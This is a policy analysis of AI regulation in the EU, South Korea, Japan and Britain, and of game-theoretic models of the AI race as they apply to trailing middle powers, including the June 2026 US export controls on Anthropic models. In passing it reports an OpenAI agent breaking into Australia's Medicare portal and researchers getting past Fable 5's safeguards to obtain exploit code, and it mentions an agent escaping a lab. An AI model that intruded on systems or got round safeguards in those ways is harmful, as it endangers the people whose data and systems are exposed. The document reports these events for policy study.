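The Omnibus added one ban, which since 2 December 2026 has prohibited selling or using AI systems in the EU that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. On the day it took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

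So the EU postponed rules that affect many ordinary companies and kept those aimed at the developers of large models.

### Does regulation slow catching up?

Many European executives think regulation makes it harder for their companies to catch up. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. A company that trails the leaders has less money and fewer specialists, so each lawyer or safety report takes a larger share of its resources. Unclear rules can do more damage than strict ones, because a company may delay a product until it knows what the rules require. The Act's technical standards were late, which made the executives' complaint more convincing.

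Some of the best evidence comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen et al., 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that launches of new apps fell by half. But the GDPR applied to every small app that handled personal data. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is the high-risk rules, which would reach a start-up selling recruitment software. Nobody can measure the effect of those rules yet because they haven't started to apply.

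The usual reply is that the model rules fall mainly on the largest developers. Most European start-ups build products on other companies' models, and the documentation duty gives them information they might not otherwise get. The November open letter argues that enforcement would benefit European companies.

This reply is right about the richest developers but overstates how high the EU's threshold is. At an assumed $2 an hour for an H100 chip doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 10²⁵ calculations cost about $14 million, close to what South Korea's Motif spent on computing for its latest model. A serious national model could therefore soon exceed the threshold, and as computing gets cheaper, more trailing developers will exceed it each year unless the Commission raises it. The maximum fine can also be larger relative to turnover for small developers, because it is never below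 €15 million, which is more than 3% of turnover for any company with sales below €500 million.

Comparisons between countries suggest that regulation isn't the main reason some trail the AI frontier. Japan's AI law has no penalties, yet its private AI investment in 2024 was about a fifth of Britain's. Britain has no general AI law, yet the best model from outside the United States and China comes from Mistral, which works under the EU's rules. These countries differ in too many other ways to rule out some effect from regulation, and Mistral might have done better under lighter rules. But Europe's developers are so far behind in chips and capital that they would still have most of the same problems without the EU's AI Act.

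### South Korea, Japan and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, supports the AI industry and also imposes binding duties on it. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI and label its output. Companies that provide AI for important decisions in areas such as health care and lending must manage its risks and keep a human in charge. Developers of the most advanced models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea.

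That threshold is ten times the EU's, or about $140 million worth of computing on the same assumptions. Motif is far below it, so for now the heaviest duties fall mostly on foreign developers. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. A large American company would hardly notice the fine, so if it complies, it will probably do so to protect its reputation and its relations with the South Korean government.

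Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, relies entirely on those relations. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies advice. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the act sets no fines. Japan's existing laws on matters such as privacy still apply. This approach suits a government that wants Japan to be an easy place to develop AI, but it would be of little use against a foreign developer that refused to answer questions.

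Britain has relied on voluntary testing of the most advanced models. In July 2025, when a member of parliament asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). A hospital regulator, for example, would check an AI tool used in a hospital. Under this arrangement, nobody is clearly responsible for an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California.

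The UK government took a small step towards regulation in October 2026, when AI minister Kanishka Narayan said it would "legislate wherever necessary". *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) describes planned changes to a cyber security bill already before parliament. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says the government is considering how to make companies report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the plan had no timetable and put no obligation on developers. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she warned that the reporting duty might apply only to the victims, such as companies that run essential services. Victims can't report incidents they don't notice, and Australia failed to notice the break-in at its Medicare portal.

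The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or stop its release. The committee proposes a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent checks, pause dangerous training and block a product.

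A British regulator could not directly stop a training run in Texas, and the committee itself notes that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. The regulator could only threaten to keep the finished model out of Britain. It would have more power over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, though DeepMind's American parent could move sensitive work elsewhere.

The government has not yet gone as far as the committee proposed. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and called for independent checks on developers, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes him as asking companies to be transparent.

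| Government | Power to demand access to a model | Maximum fine for breaking rules on advanced models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission; WSGR Data Advisor |
| South Korea | Not clearly stated in the law | 30 million won | AI Basic Act |
| Japan | No | None | AI Promotion Act |
| United Kingdom | No | None | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |

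### Regulation or evaluation for a small state

Evaluation is quicker to start because it doesn't need a law. AISI was testing an unreleased model the year after it opened. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and couldn't enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later. But an institute without legal authority can lose its access at any time, as AISI briefly did in September 2026.

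Money can't replace legal authority over developers. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the American counterpart to the UK's AISI at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's budget. Yet the White House was able to ask for first access to new models, and its influence surely came from governing the country where the developers are based.

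Regulation and evaluation both need technical staff. AISI has about 200 people, not far above the 160 supervisors that Pour Demain wants for the whole EU. A small regulator can begin with a few lawyers who check that companies have filed their documents, but it will have to take the contents on trust. It could save money by accepting test results from AISI or the EU's AI Office, which would free its own specialists to study how local hospitals and banks use the models.

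Market size matters much more for regulating AI systems than for finding flaws in them. New Zealand has about five million people, so a developer could leave with little loss if the country demanded expensive tests of its own. A skilled team in New Zealand could still find a flaw that OpenAI wants to fix. Estonia is much smaller, but it is in the EU, so its citizens benefit from rules backed by a market of about 450 million people.

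For a small country outside such a bloc, incident reporting is probably the best first rule. It puts very little burden on a developer, so even a small market is worth complying for. In the Medicare case, a duty to report within three days of discovery would have let Australia learn of the breach almost four weeks earlier. It wouldn't have shortened the nearly eight weeks that OpenAI took to discover the breach.

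## What do models of an AI race say the follower should do?

In several formal models of an AI race, the follower keeps racing even when it has almost no chance of winning, usually because racing costs it nothing. If racing costs money, a follower that is far enough behind does better by stopping.

The models come from game theory. Researchers give each player a few choices and a payoff for every outcome, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. The models show what a government has to believe for racing to make sense, but they can't predict what Canada or Japan will do because the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

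### When everyone knows who is ahead

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

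A team gets 1 for winning safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". When e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team always wins. It chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2, the follower's is 0.8 and enmity is 0.8. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, so its score (capability minus safety) is 0.7. The follower could beat that only by cutting its own safety below 0.1. Its AI would then have less than a 10% chance of working safely, so winning would be worth less than 0.1 to it. Losing is worth (1 − 0.8) × 0.5, or 0.1, so the follower has no reason to undercut the leader.

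The follower loses this race but still makes it more dangerous. The leader accepts a 50% chance of disaster only because the follower is close enough to threaten it. If the follower were 0.8 behind instead of 0.4, the leader would take every precaution.

One way to reduce the danger is to make losing less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by the winner to give part of its profits to good causes. If the winner pledges half, and all the teams consider those donations 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity in the example effectively falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.8. So a follower could make the race safer by negotiating a share of the benefits, without building anything. But it would have to trust the winner to keep its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such powerful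 AI might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### When the follower doesn't know how far behind it is

A weak team that knows its own capability but not its rivals' has little to lose by cutting corners on safety, because it can win only if everyone else is weaker still. With two teams and an enmity of 1, Armstrong and colleagues find that a team sets its safety at half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 would accept an 80% chance of disaster if it won.

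*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the weaker side sometimes wins. How often depends on the race's "decisiveness". In a highly decisive race, a small lead nearly guarantees victory, which makes cutting corners tempting. Both sides are more careful when the race is less decisive, because cutting corners gains them little.

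In one model, information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. In the main example, which sets enmity at 0.9, openness is the more dangerous condition only when decisiveness is high.

Their historical examples suggest that a follower's beliefs can matter more than its real position. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American officials thought the United States was far behind in long-range missiles and built them quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, knew how far they were behind the nuclear powers and chose not to race.

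These examples illustrate the model but don't test it. Argentina and Brazil had other reasons to stay out, including the risk of sanctions and the prospect of gaining civilian nuclear technology. The United States could recover from misjudging the missile gap, but a middle power with one chance to buy a large cluster could not recover from a similar mistake about AI. Still, the examples suggest that a trailing government should have a good estimate of the gap before it commits billions. Companies keep their newest models private, so public test scores may give a poor idea of the gap, and an institute that tests unreleased models can give its government a better estimate.

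A follower that loses the race can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues include a version of their model in which the loser runs risky tests too. In that version, the more the overall danger depends on the loser, the less both sides spend on safety, because each gets less of the benefit from its own precautions.

Other work suggests that weak followers often hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that must decide whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. When the laggard isn't very capable, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that rivals can sometimes replace the race with a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. This resembles the advice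 that middle powers should bargain for access to American models rather than build their own.

### Four possible outcomes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when two states would choose to pause developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant fields. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

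Their model has five main quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap between the leader and the follower, and is 0 when they are level.
- W is the winner's advantage. It runs from 0, where coming second is as good as coming first, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control of the AI, compared with a safe win worth 1. It can be above 1, because human extinction would be worse than losing a race.
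- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is close to 0, the state that is ahead almost always wins. Higher values leave more to luck.
- s is safety, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racing state that wins therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. A state gets 1 for a safe win, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if either loses control. Depending on the gap and how bad a catastrophe would be, the two states end up in one of four "worlds".

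| World | Leader | Follower | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Catastrophe is so costly that neither wants to race, whatever the other does |
| Trust | Does what it expects the follower to do | Does what it expects the leader to do | Both prefer a joint pause, but neither wants to be the only one pausing |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader will probably win anyway, and the follower sees a chance to overtake |
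| Preemption | Races | Races | Both fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, especially when they are nearly level |

Source: Roussel and colleagues.

The Subversion scenario is the most relevant to a distant follower. In it, the leader is far enough ahead to be careful, and the follower takes advantage of that caution.

### What the follower gains by racing

The appendix to the paper provides everything needed to calculate how much the follower gains in that situation. Let P be its chance of winning if both states pause, and Pᴿ its chance if it races while the leader pauses. Its expected payoffs are:

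Pausing: P + (1 − P)(1 − W)

Racing: Pᴿ[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − Pᴿ)(1 − W)

Subtracting the payoff for pausing from the payoff for racing gives:

Gain from racing = W(Pᴿ − P) − Pᴿ(1 − s)(1 + C)

The first part is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning. The second is the expected loss from a win that goes wrong, in which case the follower misses out on a safe win, worth 1, and also suffers C.

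The chance of winning depends on the gap and on luck. If both states pause, the follower's chance is P = 1/(1 + exp(Δ/σ)), where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x. Racing multiplies the follower's odds by exp((1 − s)/σ). When s is 0.85 and σ is 0.2, racing slightly more than doubles those odds.

Suppose that W and C are both 1, so the winner takes everything and a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. At a gap of 0.4, racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 11.9% to 22.3%. The extra chance adds 0.103 to the follower's expected payoff and the risk subtracts 0.067, for a net gain of about 0.037. At a gap of 1, the chance rises only from 0.7% to 1.4%, and the net gain is about 0.003.

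| Gap (Δ) | Chance of winning if the follower pauses | Chance if it races | Gain from racing | C above which it pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67.9% | −0.025 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 26.9% | 43.8% | 0.038 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 11.9% | 22.3% | 0.037 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 4.7% | 9.5% | 0.019 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.003 | 2.5 |

Source: calculated from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, with W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.2. The gain also assumes C = 1.

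The last two columns show that as the gap widens from 0.4 to 1, the gain from racing almost disappears, yet it takes a worse catastrophe to make the follower pause. This is because a state that is nearly level would often win safely without racing, so racing puts those wins at risk, while a state that is far behind has almost no safe wins to lose. At these settings, the follower races however far behind it is, even if it has hardly any chips.

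Racing that benefits the follower also harms the leader. At a gap of 0.4, it makes the follower 0.037 better off and the leader 0.137 worse off, partly because the leader shares the risk of catastrophe.

### When racing costs money

A distant follower races in this model because Roussel and colleagues don't include any cost of racing in the payoffs. In this report's extension of the model, k is the extra cost of racing compared with pausing, in the same units as the other payoffs. The follower now races only if its gain is greater than k. If k is 0.01, it still races at a gap of 0.4 but stops at any gap above about 0.75. It stops because of the cost, with no change in its view of the danger.

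A middle power's choice differs somewhat from the one in the model, where a state that pauses still has some chance of winning, so a pause works like slow and careful development. A middle power with no frontier project has no chance of winning, and the leading developers aren't waiting for it, despite their pauses in 2026. The more realistic question is what a government gains by joining a race that the leader is already running.

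The gain from joining is P × s × W. The harm from a catastrophe does not appear in the formula because the chance of catastrophe is 15% whichever of them wins. Joining changes only who benefits if there is no catastrophe. With the same settings, the gain is 0.101 at a gap of 0.4 and 0.0057 at a gap of 1.

Leicht estimates that an allied frontier project would cost $500 billion. At a gap of 0.4, the project would be worthwhile if a safe win were worth more than about $4.9 trillion to its members. At a gap of 1, a safe win would have to be worth about $88 trillion, which is most of a year's world output. The case for the project therefore weakens quickly as the gap grows. The relevant gap is the one that would remain after the members had spent the money, so the case also depends on how much $500 billion would narrow it. Nobody has measured Δ or σ for any real country, and these figures aren't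 enough to settle whether Europe should try.

In contest theory, economists call a similar result the "discouragement effect". A player who has fallen well behind tends to reduce its effort, because extra effort takes a lot of resources and rarely changes who wins. Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied this in the 1980s using models of research races, in which the leader can respond and may reduce its own effort once the follower has given up. The extension above is cruder, because the follower either races or doesn't and the leader doesn't respond.

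A follower may keep racing despite being behind if a new method could let it overtake the leader, or if coming second is still profitable. It may also misjudge the gap, as the United States did in the late 1950s when it wrongly believed it trailed the Soviet Union in missiles.

### Models with a moving frontier

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state decides only once. Two papers from autumn 2026 model the race over time, and both say more about how a follower could reduce risk.

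*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither company controls, and both face a risk of disaster if the more capable company gets ahead of that knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

In what the paper calls the pacing profile, the follower always races at full speed. The leader may slow down and let the follower catch up, and if they are close enough to safety by then, neither goes beyond it again. But the follower's choice results almost directly from the assumptions that development has no direct cost and that greater capability always increases profits. The follower also adds no risk while catching up, because the risk depends only on the more capable company.

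Whether the leader should wait depends on what the follower will do once they are level. In one example, the leader is exactly at the safety threshold, with a capability of 0.20 against the follower's 0.10. If both will advance no faster than safety research once the follower has caught up, the leader is better off waiting. If the follower will keep racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from waiting and 0.3448 from racing immediately. A middle power that can't catch up therefore can't persuade the leader to wait by promising to stop racing once they are level.

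A trailing government may also be able to help by funding useful safety research, since Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. In a simple version of their model with the same profit settings as their example, pacing is possible only if the risk of disaster per unit of time is at least 1 − g, where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the companies' top speed. If the risk is 0.45, pacing fails when g is 0.5 but becomes possible when g rises to 0.6. That would require safety progress to speed up by a fifth, which is a lot to expect from an institute of AISI's size.

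Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company that can hide a new model until release can build a lead before its rival reacts. At some levels of risk, pacing works only if this delay is short enough. Independent testers with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay if the companies allowed them to report what they found.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to learn from the leader as the gap closed. At the same capability, the follower's own research moves at about 13% of the leader's pace. Gan derives these numbers from targets in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of any country. The numbers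 fit the experience of followers that got close easily and then found the rest of the gap much harder to close.

Gan also assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's rate. In the model, a year of safety research at the leader's rate reduces the danger of a given system to about 36% of its previous level, while a year at half that rate reduces it only to about 60%. If both countries started with the same knowledge, the same AI would therefore be about 1.7 times as dangerous in the follower's hands after a year. The assumption seems reasonable for a country that puts nearly all its money into catching up. It would be less reasonable for Britain, which has spent years studying other countries' AI models.

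Most of the paper is about an agreement in which both countries pause and pay for monitoring. The supply of computing power keeps growing during the pause, so either country could break out faster if it cheated. After two years, the follower could secretly catch up in 5.74 months rather than 12. In the main example, monitoring stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. A verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

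In this model, a pause becomes harder to maintain when the follower spends more on computing power. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Spending on safety research and better monitoring makes the pause last longer. However, the agreement is between the two leading countries, so a middle power would have to persuade both to use any monitoring tools it developed.

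Gan's model sets the cost of racing at 0.8 and the cost of pausing at 0.2. It also assumes that the follower expects to get half of the strategic control at stake, which is generous for a middle power. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, a follower facing a racing leader should race only if it expects more than a third. At a 10% share, racing is worth 0.04 to the follower and pausing is worth 0.6. Gan's assumptions rule out cases where pausing is the better response to a racing rival, so that each country always has a reason to resume racing if the other cheats.

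### Applying the models to middle powers

Most of these models describe two rivals that are fairly close, such as the United States and China. A middle power is usually a third party, which changes the advice. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, suppose the leader's capability is 1.2, the second country's is 1.0 and a middle power's is 0.3, with enmity at 0.8 and all capabilities public. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.25. If the middle power doubles its capability to 0.6, the leader's safety level stays the same, because it depends only on the gap to the second country. If a coalition of middle powers reaches 1.1, it becomes the closest rival and the leader's safety level falls to 0.125.

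So in that example, catching up partway doesn't change the danger, and catching up almost completely increases it. A middle power therefore can't make the race safer by dropping out, because the leader still has to worry about the second country. This leaves out the ordinary benefits of a national model, such as having something to use if the country loses access to foreign models.

The models also leave out most of what trailing governments decide. Their players typically choose how fast or how carefully to develop AI, and can't fund a testing institute or a regulator instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each country's budget and assume that every country takes part. They acknowledge that if countries could choose how much to spend, the best decision might be to stay out of the race, and note that most countries have never had a nuclear weapons programme.

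*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models regulation only as a chance that someone catches an unsafe developer. In a short race where unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, rules help when an unsafe developer's risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range developers are careful anyway, and below it the rules mostly delay useful progress. The regulator isn't a player in the model and has no budget or small market that a developer could leave, so a government can't learn from the model whether it should be the one to regulate.

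Role-playing games allow a wider range of choices. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies and can negotiate with each other. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues published lessons from facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. They reported that races were destabilising, and that teams reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Facilitators' impressions help identify strategies that the equations leave out, but they are weaker evidence of what a real government would do, because players don't face the real consequences of overspending, such as hospital closures.

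The model of Roussel and colleagues can be extended to compare catching up with resilience, though this calculation is again not in their paper. Suppose the leader is racing and a middle power has enough money either to join the race or to reduce its own losses from a catastrophe, for example through better cyber defences and vaccine production. With W and C at 1, the chance of catastrophe is 15% whichever it chooses. Cutting its losses by a tenth is worth 0.015, compared with 0.0057 for joining the race at a gap of 1, and even a 4% cut would be slightly better than joining. At a gap of 0.4, however, it would have to cut its losses by about 68% to match the value of joining. In this example, resilience is the better investment for a distant follower, unless the catastrophe is one that a country cannot prepare for, such as human extinction.

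## How do security motives and commercial motives differ?

A company can still make good money in second place, as the chip designer AMD does behind Nvidia, whereas a state that comes second in military technology may have to accept the winner's terms. Governments cite both commercial and security reasons for investing in AI, often in the same speech, but the two motives lead to different decisions about racing, selling, safety and secrecy.

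### What is second place worth?

Roussel and colleagues' model represents the difference between security and commercial motives with W, the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, which is how a government that fears a decisive military defeat might see the race. W = 0.3 is closer to an ordinary market, because a safe second place is still worth 70% of a safe win.

If a follower is at a gap of 0.4, its rival pauses, and the model's other values are unchanged, the follower's better choice depends on W. At W = 1, pausing is worth 0.119 to the follower and racing 0.156, so it gains about 0.037 by racing. At W = 0.3, pausing is worth 0.736 and racing 0.700, so it gains about 0.036 by pausing. Its chances of winning and of causing a catastrophe are the same in both cases, but second place is worth more at W = 0.3, so the follower has more to lose from a catastrophe. The better choice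 changes from racing to pausing when W falls below about 0.65. These values illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of any real race.

W also affects whether to join a race the leader is already running. At a gap of 0.4, a safe win must be worth about $4.9 trillion to justify Leicht's $500 billion project if W is 1, and more than $16 trillion if W is 0.3.

The winner's advantage can differ between uses of the same technology. In an interview with Tom Reed on 19 June 2026, Leicht said that finding a new material a few months early may not matter much if a factory needs 24 months to make anything from it. But if the leader can patent its discoveries first, or its factories are so automated that each improvement quickly leads to the next, a lead of a few months could become a lasting advantage.

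W also depends on whether the leader is willing to sell. Forethought argues that the producers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the value they create. Customers have to combine AI with factories, workers and expertise, most of which are outside the United States. If that is right, a country could do well in second place as long as it can buy American AI. A leader that stops selling therefore raises W for everyone else and gives them a stronger reason to race.

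### Selling, accidents and secrecy

A company with the best model wants foreign customers, because most potential customers live abroad and their payments help fund the next model. A government that wants to stay ahead for security reasons must worry that a buyer will leak the technology or become hostile. It may still sell to allies while withholding some technology. For example, the United States has sold F-35 fighters to many allies, but Congress barred exports of the F-22.

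Companies pay for only part of the damage their accidents cause. They may lose customers and lawsuits and have to repair their products, but other people bear the rest. For example, Australian officials had to move the data after OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, give Anthropic's latest valuation as $965 billion, and a catastrophe could cost far more.

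In the model, a company that ignores other people's losses has a lower C, its loss from a catastrophe. If W is 0.5 and the gap is still 0.4, a follower with a C of 1 would lose 0.015 by racing, while one with a C of 0 would gain 0.018. Commercial motives can therefore make a race calmer, because second place is still profitable, but they can also make it more reckless, because other people bear part of the damage.

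A government can't leave others to deal with the damage from a disaster at home. But it has little more reason than a company to consider harm abroad, and if it fears defeat, it may accept a risk that no insurer would cover.

Companies keep their training methods secret but advertise what their models can do, because customers want to know. While the race is mainly commercial, a trailing government can therefore get a fair idea of the gap quite cheaply by buying a subscription and running its own tests. A secret military programme has no customers to persuade, so other governments have to rely on spies and guesswork, as American officials did with Soviet missiles. If the leaders start keeping their best models for their own security agencies, a trailing government will have to rely on the same methods and on whatever the leaders choose to disclose.

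### When the motives mix

A company that depends on defence contracts has a powerful customer that may object to its terms or its other customers. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree when renegotiating a contract, and that in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, but a company more dependent on military money might have given in.

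States also invest for profit and growth. South Korea's government wants a share of any profits from its frontier project, although the president calls a national model a strategic asset. In June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had approved an Anthropic model to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. "Leadership" could mean military strength, sales or both.

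### The restrictions of June 2026

At the start of June 2026, foreign access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best cyber model, was growing. About 50 organisations had been using it since April and had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency would join them. The next day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partner organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among those countries.

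President Donald Trump issued an executive order on AI the same day. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and other areas. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

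Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company disabled both models for everyone that night because it couldn't reliably tell foreigners from Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding but said the company would comply.

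On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organisations at around 100. Anthropic described them as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had limited the release at the government's request and planned to make the models generally available within weeks.

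The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including the foreign ones. The government later dropped the limits on GPT-5.6 too, according to Winter-Levy and colleagues.

### Official reasons and other interpretations

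Officials said little about why they had acted. Lutnick's first letter cited two legal powers but no specific danger. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

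In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House first.

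Anthropic gives a more specific account, saying the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for the researchers and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including a Chinese one, and says all of them could do it. The company trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but Kessler's account isn't detailed enough to contradict Anthropic's version.

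Outsiders have explained the order in several ways. French President Emmanuel Macron called it "strictly nationalist". Leicht thinks it was a domestic security decision that affected allies by accident. Others linked it to the Trump administration's existing dispute with Anthropic, but that can't fully explain it because OpenAI faced limits too. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider it an early sign that the United States will routinely restrict its best models.

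They also say that the government "barred" OpenAI from a public release, whereas OpenAI described a request. The difference may not have mattered much, because OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor to switch off its two newest models. Kessler later told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

The legal basis may not be secure. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely doesn't count as an export. It also notes that a bill to give the bureau power over remote access is still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A court could limit this use of export controls, but Congress could also write it into law.

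### Foreign customers and American control

In this episode, the companies' interest in selling widely conflicted with the government's interest in control. Anthropic objected that what it considered a narrow weakness didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It had filed confidentially on 1 June to sell shares to the public, and DW described the order as a potentially major setback to that plan. OpenAI argued that the government shouldn't routinely decide who gets access to new models, because this keeps the best tools from customers, cyber defenders and "global partners".

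Leicht expects a similar conflict over chips. He told Reed that Nvidia would like many buyers so that it doesn't depend on one or two, but that the US government would be much less keen to let it supply a European frontier project. His very rough guess is that such a project might need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips.

The companies still did what the government wanted. While it was getting its models back, Anthropic offered US agencies expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for government testing. It made no similar commitments to other governments. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. An ally can expect American developers to argue in Washington for foreign access, but they won't break the law to provide it.

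### Macron's response

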